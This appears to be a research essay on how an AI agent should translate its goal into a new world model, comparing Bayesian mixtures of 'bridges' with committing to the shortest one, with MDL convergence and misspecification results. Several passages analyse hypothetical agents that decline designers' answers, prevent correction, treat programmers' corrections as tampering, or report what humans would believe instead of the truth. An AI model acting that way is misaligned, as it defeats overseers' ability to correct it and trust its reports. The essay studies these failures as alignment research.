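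*Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this in terms of Bayesian regret, the average shortfall from what the agent could have achieved had it known the right reward function. The policy that is best for the average reward has the least Bayesian regret. In the corridor, going to cell 2 falls short by 0.1 if A or C is right, so its Bayesian regret is 0.08. Going to cell 3 falls short by 0.9 if B is right, so its Bayesian regret is 0.18.

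The averaged bridge works only if utility is a sum over states. Suppose the goal is to be in old cell 2 both at noon and at midnight, and the agent stands in the middle cell both times. The mixture gives this plan a value of 0.80, because a bridge that translates the middle cell as old cell 2 at noon also does so at midnight. Applying the averaged bridge b̄ separately at each time gives 0.80 × 0.80, or 0.64, as though the cell's translation could change between noon and midnight.

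### The price of a question

Things change if the agent can learn more before it acts. Suppose it can ask its designers whether the middle cell counts as old cell 2, and their answer settles the matter. According to the posterior, they will say yes with probability 65/81. The agent then goes to cell 3 and gets 1. Otherwise it goes to cell 2 and gets 0.9. On average that comes to 0.98, compared with 0.90 for the best choice without an answer, so the mixture agent should pay up to 0.08 to ask. (This equals the smallest possible regret, as it must if an answer removes all the uncertainty that matters.)

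The averaged bridge can't produce this number. It gives the middle cell a value of 0.80 and doesn't record that an answer would move that value to 1 or 0. An agent that expects an answer needs to find the best value it could reach after each possible answer, then average those values. The averaged bridge supplies only the highest average value that any single action achieves, which is never larger. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) states this inequality in general form. It holds because, whatever the answer, the best action given that answer does at least as well as any action fixed in advance.

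An agent committed to A won't give up anything to ask the question. Under A, the middle cell is old cell 2, so the answer will be yes, and cell 3 is worth 1 whether or not the agent asks.

The shortest-bridge agent may even prefer not to hear the designers' answer. Suppose the designers give the wrong answer one time in ten. A mistaken "no" would put B ahead of A and send the agent to cell 2. If the agent foresees this and judges it by A, its current bridge, it expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 from listening and 1 from ignoring them. The same unreliable answer would still be worth about 0.05 to the mixture agent.

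This does not contradict Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence never lowers a rational agent's expected utility, because the committing agent does not always meet the theorem's conditions. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists them. The agent's actions must not affect the probabilities of the states it is unsure about, its prior must be a proper probability distribution, and it must be dynamically consistent, meaning that it will later act as it now wants itself to act. The committing agent breaks the last condition whenever it foresees a change of bridge.

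The mixture agent can also go wrong if it can steer its "evidence", which it can do by pacing in the right part of the corridor. An agent can't steer genuine evidence, because its possible later probabilities, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is, must average out to its current ones. An agent that overlooked this could pace until it was almost certain of A, then collect what looked like a full 1 in the cheaper cell.

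*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* has a small example in which an agent doesn't know whether it should become a banker, in which case collecting money gives a reward of 10, or a doctor, in which case collecting a stethoscope gives a reward of 1. It can find out by visiting a parent, but every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Suppose each career has a probability of one half and the agent can fetch only one of the two objects. Going straight for the money gives an expected reward of 5, before subtracting the penalty for steps. Learning the right career first raises this to 5.5, and the detour to the nearer parent and back subtracts 0.2, so the agent should ask. If it had committed to banking, it would expect asking to lose 0.2 and gain nothing, so it wouldn't ask.

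Even when the agent can't ask, waiting may be better than acting at once. Suppose the diamond maximizer has a stock of carbon-14 that it can either make into a diamond of 24 atoms or burn as fuel to make an ordinary diamond of 9 atoms. Under the averaged bridge, the first option is worth 8, a third of 24, so the agent burns the stock. But if it knew which bridge was right, it would get 9 with probability 2/3 and 24 with probability 1/3, or 14 on average. If utility loses 1 percent of its value with each step of delay, waiting is better as long as the chance of learning which bridge is right is above about 1.8 percent per step. The committing agent burns the stock at once, since a carbon-14 diamond is worthless under its bridge.

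Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a formula for situations like this. A human reveals the true reward function R with a fixed probability p at each step. Until then, the agent behaves optimally if it maximizes

R′(s) = (1 − p) · E[R(s)] + p · E[V*(s)],

with future rewards discounted somewhat more steeply than usual. Here V*(s) is the most the agent could obtain from state s onward if it knew R, and both averages run over the possible reward functions. The first term corresponds to the averaged bridge. The second rewards the agent for staying in states from which it can do well whatever R turns out to be, like a driver who waits for the next order at a spot within easy reach of many likely customers. If the expected wait for the answer grows without limit, the agent can't do better than to maximize the average reward.

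Keeping options open can be dangerous. Turner and his coauthors warn that an agent might prevent people from correcting it so that it can better pursue its current objective, or wander too far away for anyone to reach. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) calls for a narrower approach, in which an agent carries out plans with large effects but pauses to learn more about the reward when it is about to destroy an option.

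Good's theorem is about facts, and the meaning of an old goal may not be a fact. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart for agents that are unsure of their own values. Their agent distinguishes two versions of an option it had treated as one thing, and thinks one version might be better than the other. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realize that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind.

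Reflecting before acting has positive expected value for such an agent under broad conditions, provided that its current valuation of the option equals the average of the valuations it might reach. The mixture agent meets this condition in the corridor, since it values the middle cell at 0.80 now and will still value it at 0.80 on average after the answer. The committing agent fails it, because it values the cell at 1 now, but its average valuation after the answer, weighted by the posterior, is only 0.80.

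An agent that commits to the shortest bridge can still value information about which state the world is in, while taking its model as correct. The agent in *Model-based Utility Functions* keeps watching its sensors because the pattern from which it guesses the hidden variable isn't perfectly regular. To make it learn a model in the first place, Hibbard gives it a separate training utility function until a set time, and suggests mixing that function with its main one afterwards if the agent should go on learning. A committing agent would need a similar addition to value information about other bridges.

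## Which of the two learns faster from evidence?

An agent that starts with the wrong bridge does less harm if evidence soon corrects the mistake. Prediction theory has precise results on how quickly mixtures and shortest codes make this correction. Those results are about forecasting data, so to apply them we first have to turn each bridge into a forecaster.

Suppose the diamond maximizer can still send samples to a laboratory that uses the old atomic vocabulary. The agent knows each sample's state in the new model, and the laboratory reports either "diamond" or "not diamond". As in the corridor, a bridge combined with the old model and a noise term gives every report a probability, so the bridges become ordinary hypotheses about the sequence of reports. The agent may choose its samples however it likes. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression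 and Classification*, allow any mechanism to produce the inputs, as long as the outputs follow the true hypothesis.

We assume for now that one candidate gives the reports exactly their true probabilities. Its prior weight w is 2^−K for a bridge of K bits. The error in a round is the squared difference between the forecast and the true probability, summed over the possible reports. We measure how fast each method learns by its expected total error over an endless sequence of rounds.

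### Fourteen against a million

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the expected total error of the mixture's averaged forecasts is at most ln(1/w). If the true bridge is 20 bits long, the bound is 20 × 0.693, or about 14. Since the total is finite, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. The expected number of rounds in which the forecast is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 1,400.

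Minimum description length (MDL) means choosing the hypothesis with the shortest code for the data. Poland and Hutter distinguish two ways to forecast with it. Static MDL uses the forecast of the hypothesis that gives the shortest two-part code for the data so far, as an agent under the committing policy would. Dynamic MDL finds a new shortest code for each possible next report. A hypothesis's weight is its prior times the probability it gives the data. The dynamic probability of "diamond" is the weight of the best hypothesis for the data with "diamond" added, divided by the weight of the best hypothesis for the data alone. The values for all possible reports can add up to more than 1, so they usually need to be normalized.

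Static MDL is the common choice in practice. Training one neural network with a complexity penalty and using only that network is roughly static MDL. Dynamic MDL needs almost as much computation as the full mixture.

| Forecaster | Limit on total error | With a 20-bit truth |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture | ln(1/w) | 14 |
| Dynamic MDL, normalized | 1/w + ln(1/w) | 1.05 million |
| Dynamic MDL, not normalized | 8/w | 8.4 million |
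| Static MDL | 21/w | 22 million |

Each extra bit in the true bridge's description adds 0.69 to the mixture's limit but roughly doubles the other limits. An agent that plans ahead also needs to forecast several reports at once. For static MDL, *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) gives a limit of 21 · h · 2^K on the total error of forecasts h steps ahead, and proves that forecasts of the whole infinite future also converge.

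### Where the exponential comes from

The proofs for the mixture and for dynamic MDL begin in the same way. In any round, the squared error is at most the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the forecast, measured with natural logarithms. Over many rounds the expected divergences add up to the expected value of

ln [P(x) / M(x)],

where x is the whole sequence of reports, P(x) is its true probability and M(x) is the probability the mixture gives it. The mixture contains the true bridge with weight w, so M(x) is at least w · P(x). The ratio therefore never exceeds 1/w, and its logarithm never exceeds ln(1/w). That completes the proof for the mixture.

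Dynamic MDL replaces the mixture's sum with its largest term, R(x), which is the largest product of a bridge's prior weight and the probability it gives x. R(x) is also at least w · P(x), so the same step gives ln(1/w) again. But R is not a probability distribution. One bridge may be best if the next report is "diamond" and another if it is "not diamond", and then the two values of R add up to more than R had before the report. For instance, if two bridges have equal weight and assign probability 1 to opposite reports, dynamic MDL gives both reports probability 1, and normalizing cuts each to one half.

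Normalizing therefore adds some loss in every round. Poland and Hutter show that this added loss is at most the surplus in R divided by R(x). To find its expected value, they multiply by the true probability P(x), and P(x)/R(x) can be as large as 1/w. The surpluses add up to at most 1 over all sequences and rounds, since most terms cancel from one round to the next. The expected total added loss is therefore at most 1/w, rather than the logarithm of 1/w.

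### A thousand cut-offs

An upper limit of a million doesn't show that MDL ever does that badly. Poland and Hutter give an example that comes within about a factor of two of the limit for normalized dynamic MDL. In a version with diamonds, 1,023 samples are lined up from lightest to heaviest. One bridge counts all of them as diamond. Each of the other 1,023 bridges counts only the samples before its cut-off, and there is one cut-off just before each sample. All 1,024 bridges are 10 bits long, and none allows for noise. The laboratory tests the samples in order and reports "diamond" every time.

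Before each report, exactly one of the surviving bridges predicts "not diamond", and the report eliminates it. The mixture gives "not diamond" a probability of 1/1,024 in the first round, 1/1,023 in the second, and finally 1/2 in the last. Its errors are

2/1,024² + 2/1,023² + … + 2/2²,

which comes to about 1.3. More than half of this is from the last two rounds. Normalized dynamic MDL gives "not diamond" a probability of 1/2 in *every* round, because it compares only the best bridge on each side and ignores how many others agree with it. That is an error of 1/2 in each of 1,023 rounds, or 511.5 in total.

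All the surviving bridges have the same weight, so static MDL's total error depends on how it breaks ties. If it picks the bridge without a cut-off, it never makes an error. If it always picks the bridge with the next cut-off, it predicts the wrong report with probability 1 every time. Each error counts 2, for a total of 2,046. Picking a survivor at random gives a total of about 13 on average. Poland and Hutter don't give these totals, but they are easy to work out.

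The bad case also arises without exact ties, if earlier cut-offs have very slightly shorter codes than later ones and the bridge without a cut-off has the longest code. But a language that assigned codes this way would be odd. Normally the bridge without a cut-off would have the shortest code, because it has no number to specify, and static MDL would then be right from the start.

An agent that can choose the order of the samples could also avoid this problem by testing the heaviest sample first. Every bridge with a cut-off excludes that sample, so a single report of "diamond" on it eliminates all 1,023 rivals. The mixture agent can see that this test is worth a sacrifice, but the committing agent would sacrifice nothing for it, or for an answer from its designers.

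### Errors that are large only in total

*MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* (Poland and Hutter, 2006) obtains the exponential rate again using only coin flips. The true coin is fair, and the other hypotheses give heads a probability of 1/2 + 1/4, 1/2 + 1/8, 1/2 + 1/16 and so on. All the hypotheses are equally long. The paper proves that with 2^N hypotheses, static MDL has a total squared error of at least (2^N − 5)/84, counting only the probability of heads. For 20-bit hypotheses this lower bound is about 12,500, while the mixture's total error, counted the same way, is at most 7.

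This is much less serious than it looks. Telling a fair coin from one whose chance of heads is off by 2^−k takes on the order of 4^k tosses. Until then, static MDL may pick the wrong coin, but its squared error is only about 4^−k, so each of the million rivals adds a similar small amount to the total. The thousandth rival adds its share after roughly 4^1000 tosses, so no agent will run long enough to accumulate most of the total error of 12,500. The expected error at toss n is at most a small multiple of K/n, with an extra logarithmic factor in the simplest version of the proof. Poland and Hutter call this behavior tolerable in practice, unlike the cut-off example, where the error stays large for as long as there are rivals.

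Bridges look more like the cut-offs than the coins. Rival bridges, like the two carbon bridges, usually agree about most samples and disagree completely about a few, rather than differing slightly on every one. If each rival has its own exceptions and the laboratory tests those exceptions one at a time, large errors can continue for many rounds.

How fast MDL learns seems to depend more on the false hypotheses than on the true one. In the coin example, it learns slowly because hypotheses extremely close to the truth have descriptions at least as short as the truth's. Poland and Hutter prove that if close rivals need long descriptions, static MDL's total error is of order K, like the mixture's limit. This holds, for example, if the hypotheses are binary fractions and each digit adds at least one bit to the description. In their simulations with such a code, the total error was no more than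 about K/2. With only N hypotheses about a coin, static MDL's total error is at most of order N + K.

For independent data, the error in a single round shrinks quickly if the prior weights fall off fast enough, or if MDL counts each bit of a hypothesis's description as slightly more than one bit of misfit. An awkward programming language can still make the total error large. Poland and Hutter (2004), in *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences*, construct a universal computer on which almost every N-bit program outputs one of the troublesome coins, and the total error is again of order 2^N.

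### From forecasts to choices

Squared error matters to an agent only if it leads to bad choices. Suppose that in each round the agent either keeps a sample or burns it, and that the report then fixes its loss at some number between 0 and 1. Let L be the expected total loss of an agent that knows the true probabilities. Poland and Hutter prove that an agent that acts on an MDL forecast expects to lose at most

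L + 2√(2cL/w) + 2c/w,

where c is 2 for normalized dynamic MDL and 21 for static MDL. The average extra loss per round tends to zero, whatever the loss function. But for a 20-bit truth and L = 0, the limit for static MDL is 44 million, so the guarantee says little about any realistic number of rounds.

Their argument works for any forecaster whose total Hellinger distance from the truth has a limit. Hellinger distance is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. For the mixture, the limit is again ln(1/w), and replacing c/w with it in the argument gives a maximum loss of about 28 when L = 0.

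The cap of 1 on losses matters here. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under the first, every report will be "diamond", and under the second, each report is a fair coin toss between "diamond" and "not diamond". The second is true, and the first report is "diamond". Static MDL then switches to the first hypothesis and gives "not diamond" a probability of zero, so an agent that relied on it would bet any amount against that report. The mixture gives "not diamond" a probability of 1/6.

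The theorem also covers only losses that can be detected from the reports. If the laboratory never tests a certain kind of sample, an agent can forecast every report perfectly and still assign the wrong value to samples of that kind.

### When no candidate is right

So far, one candidate has always given the reports their true probabilities. Poland and Hutter say that this condition is essential in general. They also consider it very weak if the list contains *every* computable hypothesis, because then the data only have to come from some computable process. For bridges, such a list would have to include an exact model of how the laboratory writes its reports, with all the habits of its staff. If that model takes 1,000 bits, the mixture's limit is 693, while static MDL's is a number with 303 digits. (A perfect model of the staff's habits might also be a poor guide to what the designers meant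 by diamond.)

With a more modest list, both methods can fail forever. In *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford construct a problem of predicting a yes-or-no label. One rule is wrong in 20 percent of cases. Infinitely many others are always right in easy cases and right half the time in hard ones. If 72 percent of cases are hard, each of these rules is wrong in 36 percent of all cases.

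After m cases, some guessing rule will have been right every time by luck. Each hard case eliminates about half the rules with a perfect record, so the agent has to go roughly 2^(0.72m) places down the list to find one, and naming it takes about 0.72m bits. The good rule has a short name, but encoding which fifth of the labels it gets wrong takes about 0.722m bits. The lucky rule is therefore shorter in total, so static MDL picks it. That rule will eventually make a mistake, but by then another will have a perfect record. Static MDL therefore stays 16 percentage points worse than the best rule on its list, however much data it gets.

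Grünwald and Langford make the guessing rules wrong slightly more than half the time in hard cases. A majority vote among them is therefore wrong too, so averaging over many guessers doesn't help the mixture. Giving the good rule a prior probability of 99 percent, or any other number below 1, doesn't help either.

In one version of the problem, the good rule is the best possible one, and the only mistake in its hypothesis is the noise term, which spreads errors evenly over all cases when they all occur in the hard ones. This would be a natural mistake with bridges, because a laboratory is likely to be reliable about ordinary diamonds and erratic about borderline samples. Even in the corridor, the noise term gave every step the same chance of error, although bridge A goes wrong only between new cells 2 and 3.

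The failure requires a very rich list, which the corridor lacks because there are only 4^5 = 1,024 deterministic maps from five cells to four. A different score also avoids the failure. Grünwald and Langford add a penalty to each rule's observed error rate, equal to the square root of (ln(1/P) + ln m)/2m, where P is the rule's prior probability. In their example, a lucky guesser scores 0 for errors and about 0.5 for the penalty. The good rule scores 0.2 for errors plus a penalty that shrinks to zero, so its total is eventually lower.

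### Giving the data less weight

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar failure in a much more ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points. The true curve is a flat line at zero. About half the points lie exactly on it, at a single spot, and the rest scatter around it. The models are polynomials with the same amount of noise everywhere. The points on the line make the noise look smaller than it is elsewhere, and the posterior moves to increasingly complicated curves as data accumulate. The same method did very well when they trained it on only the scattered points.

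The mixture's forecasts do badly in squared error but still beat those of the best single curve when measured in bits, because an average of many curves can behave unlike any one of them. An agent might therefore compress the laboratory's reports extremely well while its posterior concentrates on poor bridges.

Their repair is to raise the likelihood to a power η, usually below 1, which they call the learning rate. The result is known as a tempered posterior. For bridges, it is proportional to

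2^−[K(b) + η · L(D | b)],

so that with η = 1/2, each bit of misfit counts as half a bit. In the corridor, the totals for A, B and C then change from 18, 20 and 24 bits to 15, 17 and 16. C's probability rises from 0.01 to 0.29, and A's falls from 0.79 to 0.57. With η = 1/4, C becomes the shortest bridge, so tempering can change the committing agent's choice as well. For that agent, it is the same thing as charging extra for each bit of a hypothesis's description, which is one of the adjustments that helped MDL with independent data.

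Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data with a method called SafeBayes, which tends to pick a small value when the ordinary posterior fails to concentrate. In one run with 100 points, it chose about 0.4 and predicted very well. Learning η by ordinary Bayesian methods worked much less well. They caution that it isn't yet clear how often the ordinary posterior fails in this way on real data.

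### If there is no exact bridge to find

If the old model was wrong about the world, there may be no exact bridge. De Blanc's corridor is an example, since no map makes four cells behave like five. In such cases, every bridge has zero probability of being exactly right, so a bridge's posterior probability must mean something else. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews a reading that doesn't require any hypothesis to be true, in which the posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying close to the prior.

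On well-behaved lists, the posterior then settles on the hypothesis closest to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence. If there is a single closest bridge, the mixture agent and the committing agent end up acting on the same one, and more data won't take them any closer to the truth. Grünwald's blog post *It's MDL Jim, but not as we know it* mentions a better case, in which no candidate is exact but some come arbitrarily close. Bayesian inference then converges to the truth, though it may need more data than other methods.

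In the corridor, A and B can be equally close. Suppose the agent starts in the middle cell, tosses a coin to choose left or right, takes one step that way, and steps back. A is wrong on both steps of a trip to the left and B on both steps of a trip to the right, so each trip shifts the comparison by 10 bits in favor of the one that was right. After 100 trips, the numbers of left and right trips will typically differ by about 10, which makes a gap of 100 bits. The mixture agent is then practically certain of either A or B, depending only on the coin tosses, so averaging over bridges does not protect it here.

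Tempering helps at first. With a learning rate of η = 0.02, the 100-bit gap between A and B shrinks to 2 bits, so both keep a substantial share of the posterior. C is wrong on all 200 steps and trails the average of A and B by 500 bits. Tempering reduces that to 10 bits, which is still more than C's shorter program can make up for. But after 10,000 trips, the typical gap between A and B is 1,000 bits, or 20 after tempering, and the agent is again nearly certain without good reason. To prevent this, the learning rate would have to keep falling as the log grows.

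Tempering also doesn't change how misfit is measured. Jewson describes methods that replace the log-likelihood with another loss, such as one that gives less influence to a few very surprising observations. Many of these losses lead to the exactly right hypothesis if there is one, but if there isn't, different losses can lead to different hypotheses even with unlimited data. Designers who expect no exact bridge would therefore have to decide which translation errors matter most, because they can't learn that from the evidence.

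## What if no evidence can tell two bridges apart?

More evidence eventually separates two bridges that make different predictions. But some bridges are prediction-equivalent, meaning they assign the same probability to every possible observation and differ only in the values they assign.

Suppose the diamond maximizer's old model has two kinds of carbon token, type 6 and type 6b, perhaps because the programmers wanted a separate label for synthetic stones. Both form the same bonds and give the same instrument readings, but the utility function counts only type 6. One bridge translates carbon-14 as type 6 and another translates it as type 6b. Whatever the agent does with a lump of carbon-14, the old model predicts the same readings under both bridges.

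### Odds that never move

For two bridges, Bayes's rule says

P(b₁ | D) / P(b₂ | D) = 2^[K(b₂) − K(b₁)] · P(D | b₁) / P(D | b₂).

If the bridges are prediction-equivalent, the last fraction is 1 for every possible D, so the odds depend only on the bridges' lengths. If the type-6 bridge takes 10 bits and the type-6b bridge takes 12, the odds start at 4 to 1 and stay there no matter how many observations the agent makes. The committing agent values a carbon-14 atom in a diamond at 1 forever, and the mixture agent values it at 0.8 forever. If the programmers wanted only ordinary carbon, both agents have the wrong values, and they can predict every experiment perfectly without finding out. The convergence theorems still hold, but they cover only the forecasts. Tempering doesn't help either, since it shrinks two equal misfits by the same factor.

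The mixture agent keeps a slight preference for ordinary carbon. It will give up a 10-atom ordinary diamond only for a carbon-14 diamond of at least 13 atoms. But if the type-6b bridge were 30 bits longer instead of 2 bits longer, that preference would shrink to about one part in a billion.

As with A and B in the corridor, a change of description language could just as well put the type-6b bridge ahead by 2 bits. Data eventually outweigh a constant shift like this when two hypotheses predict different things, but these two bridges predict the same things, so no data can outweigh it. The usual defense of simplicity priors is that priors built on different languages converge, but only their predictions converge, not the weights they give to these two bridges. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that even the predictions can fail to converge for the computable approximations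 that a real agent would have to use.

Physicists can ignore ties of this kind. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post, describes a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle just as general relativity predicts. No data will ever change the relative probability of the two theories, but this does no harm because either one gives the right predictions. But the post argues that a tie between candidate preferences can have vast consequences, because an AI may maximize whichever one it settles on.

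### Mistakes that look like values

The spare token type is contrived, but human error can easily produce similar ties. Suppose the laboratory reports "not diamond" for every carbon-14 sample. Either carbon-14 doesn't count and the laboratory is accurate, or it does count and the laboratory is always wrong. An agent that allows for errors has to weigh each bridge together with an account of the errors, and these two combinations predict the same reports. The prior gives more weight to the first because an accurate laboratory needs no extra rule. If the laboratory is in fact wrong, the agent's preference for simpler explanations will lead it to build the mistake into its goal.

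The closest formal result concerns people instead of laboratories. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer trying to infer a person's reward function from their behavior. The observer already knows the person's policy, which is the action they would take in every state, so more watching would add nothing. To explain the policy, the observer needs a reward function and a planner, which is a procedure that turns reward functions into policies. Any reward function fits, because some planner turns it into the person's policy.

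One would hope that the simplest pair is at least a sensible one. But Armstrong and Mindermann show that three useless pairs are always close to the minimum length:

- a planner that ignores its input and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else
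- a planner that takes the action with the *lowest* immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function

The three useless pairs are short because applying the planner to the reward function in any pair that fits gives the policy. A program for the policy is therefore at most a few bits longer than the shortest pair that fits, and each useless pair takes only a few more bits to build from the policy. So a sensible explanation can be shorter than these three by at most a small constant.

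A similar trick is to negate both the planner and the reward function in the sensible explanation. A person who pursues their goals with ordinary human biases then becomes one who wants the exact opposite but fails in a way that produces the same behavior. The new description is hardly longer.

Whether "hardly" is accurate depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that in some languages the sensible pair has the one-digit code 0 and every other pair has an extremely long code. Their result assumes a language in which short programs can negate a function or pick the largest of several numbers.

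They prove that the useless pairs are short, but only conjecture that the sensible one is much longer. They argue that it must include a lot of detail about human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A sensible pair has to specify how strong this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and the same person may answer differently if the questions come in a different order. So the pair contains information that the behavior doesn't. This argument seems plausible to me, but it is much weaker support than the proof that the useless pairs are short.

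A reader commenting on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives an example. Someone who drinks coffee every morning might prefer not to, but be unable to wake up without it. Someone who has never tried heroin would probably want it after trying it, so one could equally call not taking heroin a mistake. Either interpretation, preference or mistake, can fit everything the person does, and an AI that acted on the wrong one would be dangerous.

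This ambiguity is more limited for bridges than for reward functions, because the old utility function is fixed and a bridge can only map to old states, each of which comes with its own predictions. To reverse all the agent's values, a bridge would have to swap good old states for bad ones that behave identically, and an old model may contain no such pairs. The ambiguity returns when the agent also has to guess which of its designers' labels are mistakes.

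### The honest translator may be long

Simplicity can also count against the right bridge. Research on eliciting latent knowledge looks for ways to train a "reporter", a program that answers questions about what a powerful predictive model has inferred. A standard example is whether a diamond is still in its vault. An honest reporter finds the predictor's own variables for the diamond and translates them into an answer. A rival reporter answers with its prediction of what a human looking at the evidence would believe. If humans supply all the training answers and get them right, both reporters fit those answers.

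The honest reporter may have to translate from a very large and sophisticated model, which could take a long program, and a strong simplicity requirement would then rule it out. K(b) reduces this problem a little because it takes both world models as given, so the honest bridge only has to contain directions for finding diamonds in the new model, not the model itself. But if the model is tangled, the directions may be long too. Suppose they take 500 bits, and a rival that fits equally well takes 400. The honest bridge then has 2^−100 of the rival's weight, and with utilities of any ordinary size, the mixture agent behaves just like the agent that commits to the shortest bridge.

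Even when all the candidate bridges are short, the simplest may be right for one object and wrong for another. If a machine rebuilt a diamond as its mirror image, atom by atom, it would still be a diamond. A dog rebuilt this way would look healthy and then starve, because its body could no longer use any food on Earth. Someone who had never heard of left- and right-handed molecules would label both copies as fine. Seeing where the simple rule "ignore left and right" should stop applying requires some knowledge of what people want from dogs and diamonds.

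### What is the posterior about?

It is hard to say what a posterior of 0.8 for the type-6 bridge is about, because nothing anyone could observe depends on whether that bridge is correct.

Defenders of MDL can avoid this question when they make predictions. Grünwald, for example, doesn't require that any hypothesis on the list be true, because a short code is useful if it captures regularities in the data. But prediction-equivalent bridges capture the same regularities, so this defense gives an agent no reason to act on one instead of the other.

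There may be a hidden fact about what the designers meant. If so, the posterior is an ordinary degree of belief, and standard decision theory recommends the mixture. Committing to the shortest bridge is a shortcut that lowers expected utility by at most 0.2 here if all utilities lie between 0 and 1. It also makes sense to ask the designers what they meant, and if their answers count as observations, the bridges are no longer prediction-equivalent.

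However, if an agent that gives the shorter translation odds of 4 to 1 is well calibrated, designers should turn out to have meant that translation in about four out of five such cases. Kraft's inequality doesn't connect program length to what designers mean, so the agent needs a further assumption that does. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative. They infer that humans must share some of them, because people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, even though behavior alone can't settle either question.

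Perhaps there is no fact about which bridge is correct, and the weights measure how much the agent *cares* about each translation. Only the product of a bridge's weight and its translated utility affects what the mixture agent does, so we can't tell from its behavior whether a weight is a belief or a degree of concern. Arbital makes a similar point about an agent whose hypotheses include only classical atoms. The agent would behave the same whether it gave zero probability to every universe made of quarks or gave all those universes the same utility.

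On this reading, the mixture agent simply values carbon-14 at four-fifths of ordinary carbon, and the committing agent values the two equally. Neither can be mistaken, and the earlier calculations of regret lose their meaning. The agent also has no reason to ask its designers anything. A comment under the post about angels observes that an agent that cared about angels would pay to stop anyone from changing its prior, even though the change wouldn't affect a single prediction. The diamond maximizer could likewise treat a correction from its programmers as tampering, whereas an agent that believed in a hidden fact would pay to hear it. The numbers inside the two agents might be identical. (It is also hard to see why anyone would *want* an agent's concern for carbon-14 to depend on the length of a program.)

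### If the old goal leaves the question open

The goal might also be indeterminate. It clearly covers ordinary carbon and clearly excludes lead, but nothing about it settles the case of carbon-14. Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, studies choices of this kind with a story about personal identity. Alpha, who cares only about his own future, is about to enter a machine. Someone called Omega will come out, and it will be indeterminate whether Omega is Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a deal in which he pays a small sum now and Omega receives a fortune. Williams gives the outcomes these utilities:

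| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Reject | +10 | −90 |

If the machine killed Alpha with probability one half and otherwise left him alone, investing would be worth 0 on average and rejecting would be worth −40, so he should invest. But if the question has no answer, Alpha has no probabilities to use in calculating an average. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, which permits an action if it is best under at least one acceptable way of making the question precise, so here it permits both investing and rejecting.

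Applied to bridges, Caprice favors committing to a single one. The committing agent always does what is best under the shortest bridge, so the rule permits its choices as long as that bridge is acceptable. The mixture agent sometimes breaks the rule, as when it made one diamond of each kind, which is not the best choice under any single bridge. Williams describes his account as taking an "anti-compromise stance".

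But Caprice gives the *shortest* bridge no special status. Williams also proposes a stricter rule, Randomize, under which the agent picks each action with a probability equal to the share of acceptable interpretations that support it. An agent that always followed the shortest bridge would break this rule. Williams objects to a similar pattern in Alpha. If Alpha rejected the deal however large the prize, he would in effect be treating Omega as somebody else, when whether Omega is Alpha was meant to be an open question.

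Random choices can add up to a loss. Suppose Alpha invests, and the broker then offers half his money back if he cancels the deal. Investing is best if Alpha is Omega, and canceling is best if he isn't. If he does both, he ends up 5 units worse off than if he had rejected the first offer, whoever Omega is. Williams therefore has a rule that once Alpha has acted on one interpretation, he sets aside those that would have recommended something else. A diamond maximizer that followed this rule couldn't turn its stock into carbon-14 and then back again.

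The philosopher Adam Elga found a further problem. Suppose Alpha can earn 1 unit by putting off the decision for five minutes. He knows he will then choose at random, so waiting is worth +56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't. Acting at once can get him +100 in the first case and −90 in the second, so waiting looks worse under both interpretations. Yet waiting would add 1 unit to whatever he chooses. Williams agrees that Alpha should wait, and looks for ways to adjust the rule.

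Williams doesn't claim that every kind of indeterminacy calls for this treatment. *Indeterminate Oughts* (Williams 2017) evaluates three categories of view about how to act when it is indeterminate what one morally ought to do. The case against the mixture therefore depends on one theory among several.

### Concepts that survive a change of model

Some goals never give rise to these ties. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of everything they might observe in two parts of the world. Each agent explains the observations with latent variables, which are quantities that appear in the model but not in the data. Wentworth and Lorell require each agent's latent variable to account for everything the two parts have in common, so that the parts are independent given its value.

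Alice can then be sure that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if each part of the world by itself determines her variable. If each part does, the two parts share that information, and Bob's variable has to contain whatever they share. Conversely, Bob could use either part as his latent variable, so Alice has no guarantee unless each part alone determines her variable.

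The temperature of a gas nearly meets these conditions. Any sizable chunk of the gas reveals the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant chunks are nearly independent. The theorem allows for small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. Both batches usually have the same majority, and seeing one batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the other batch's majority. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

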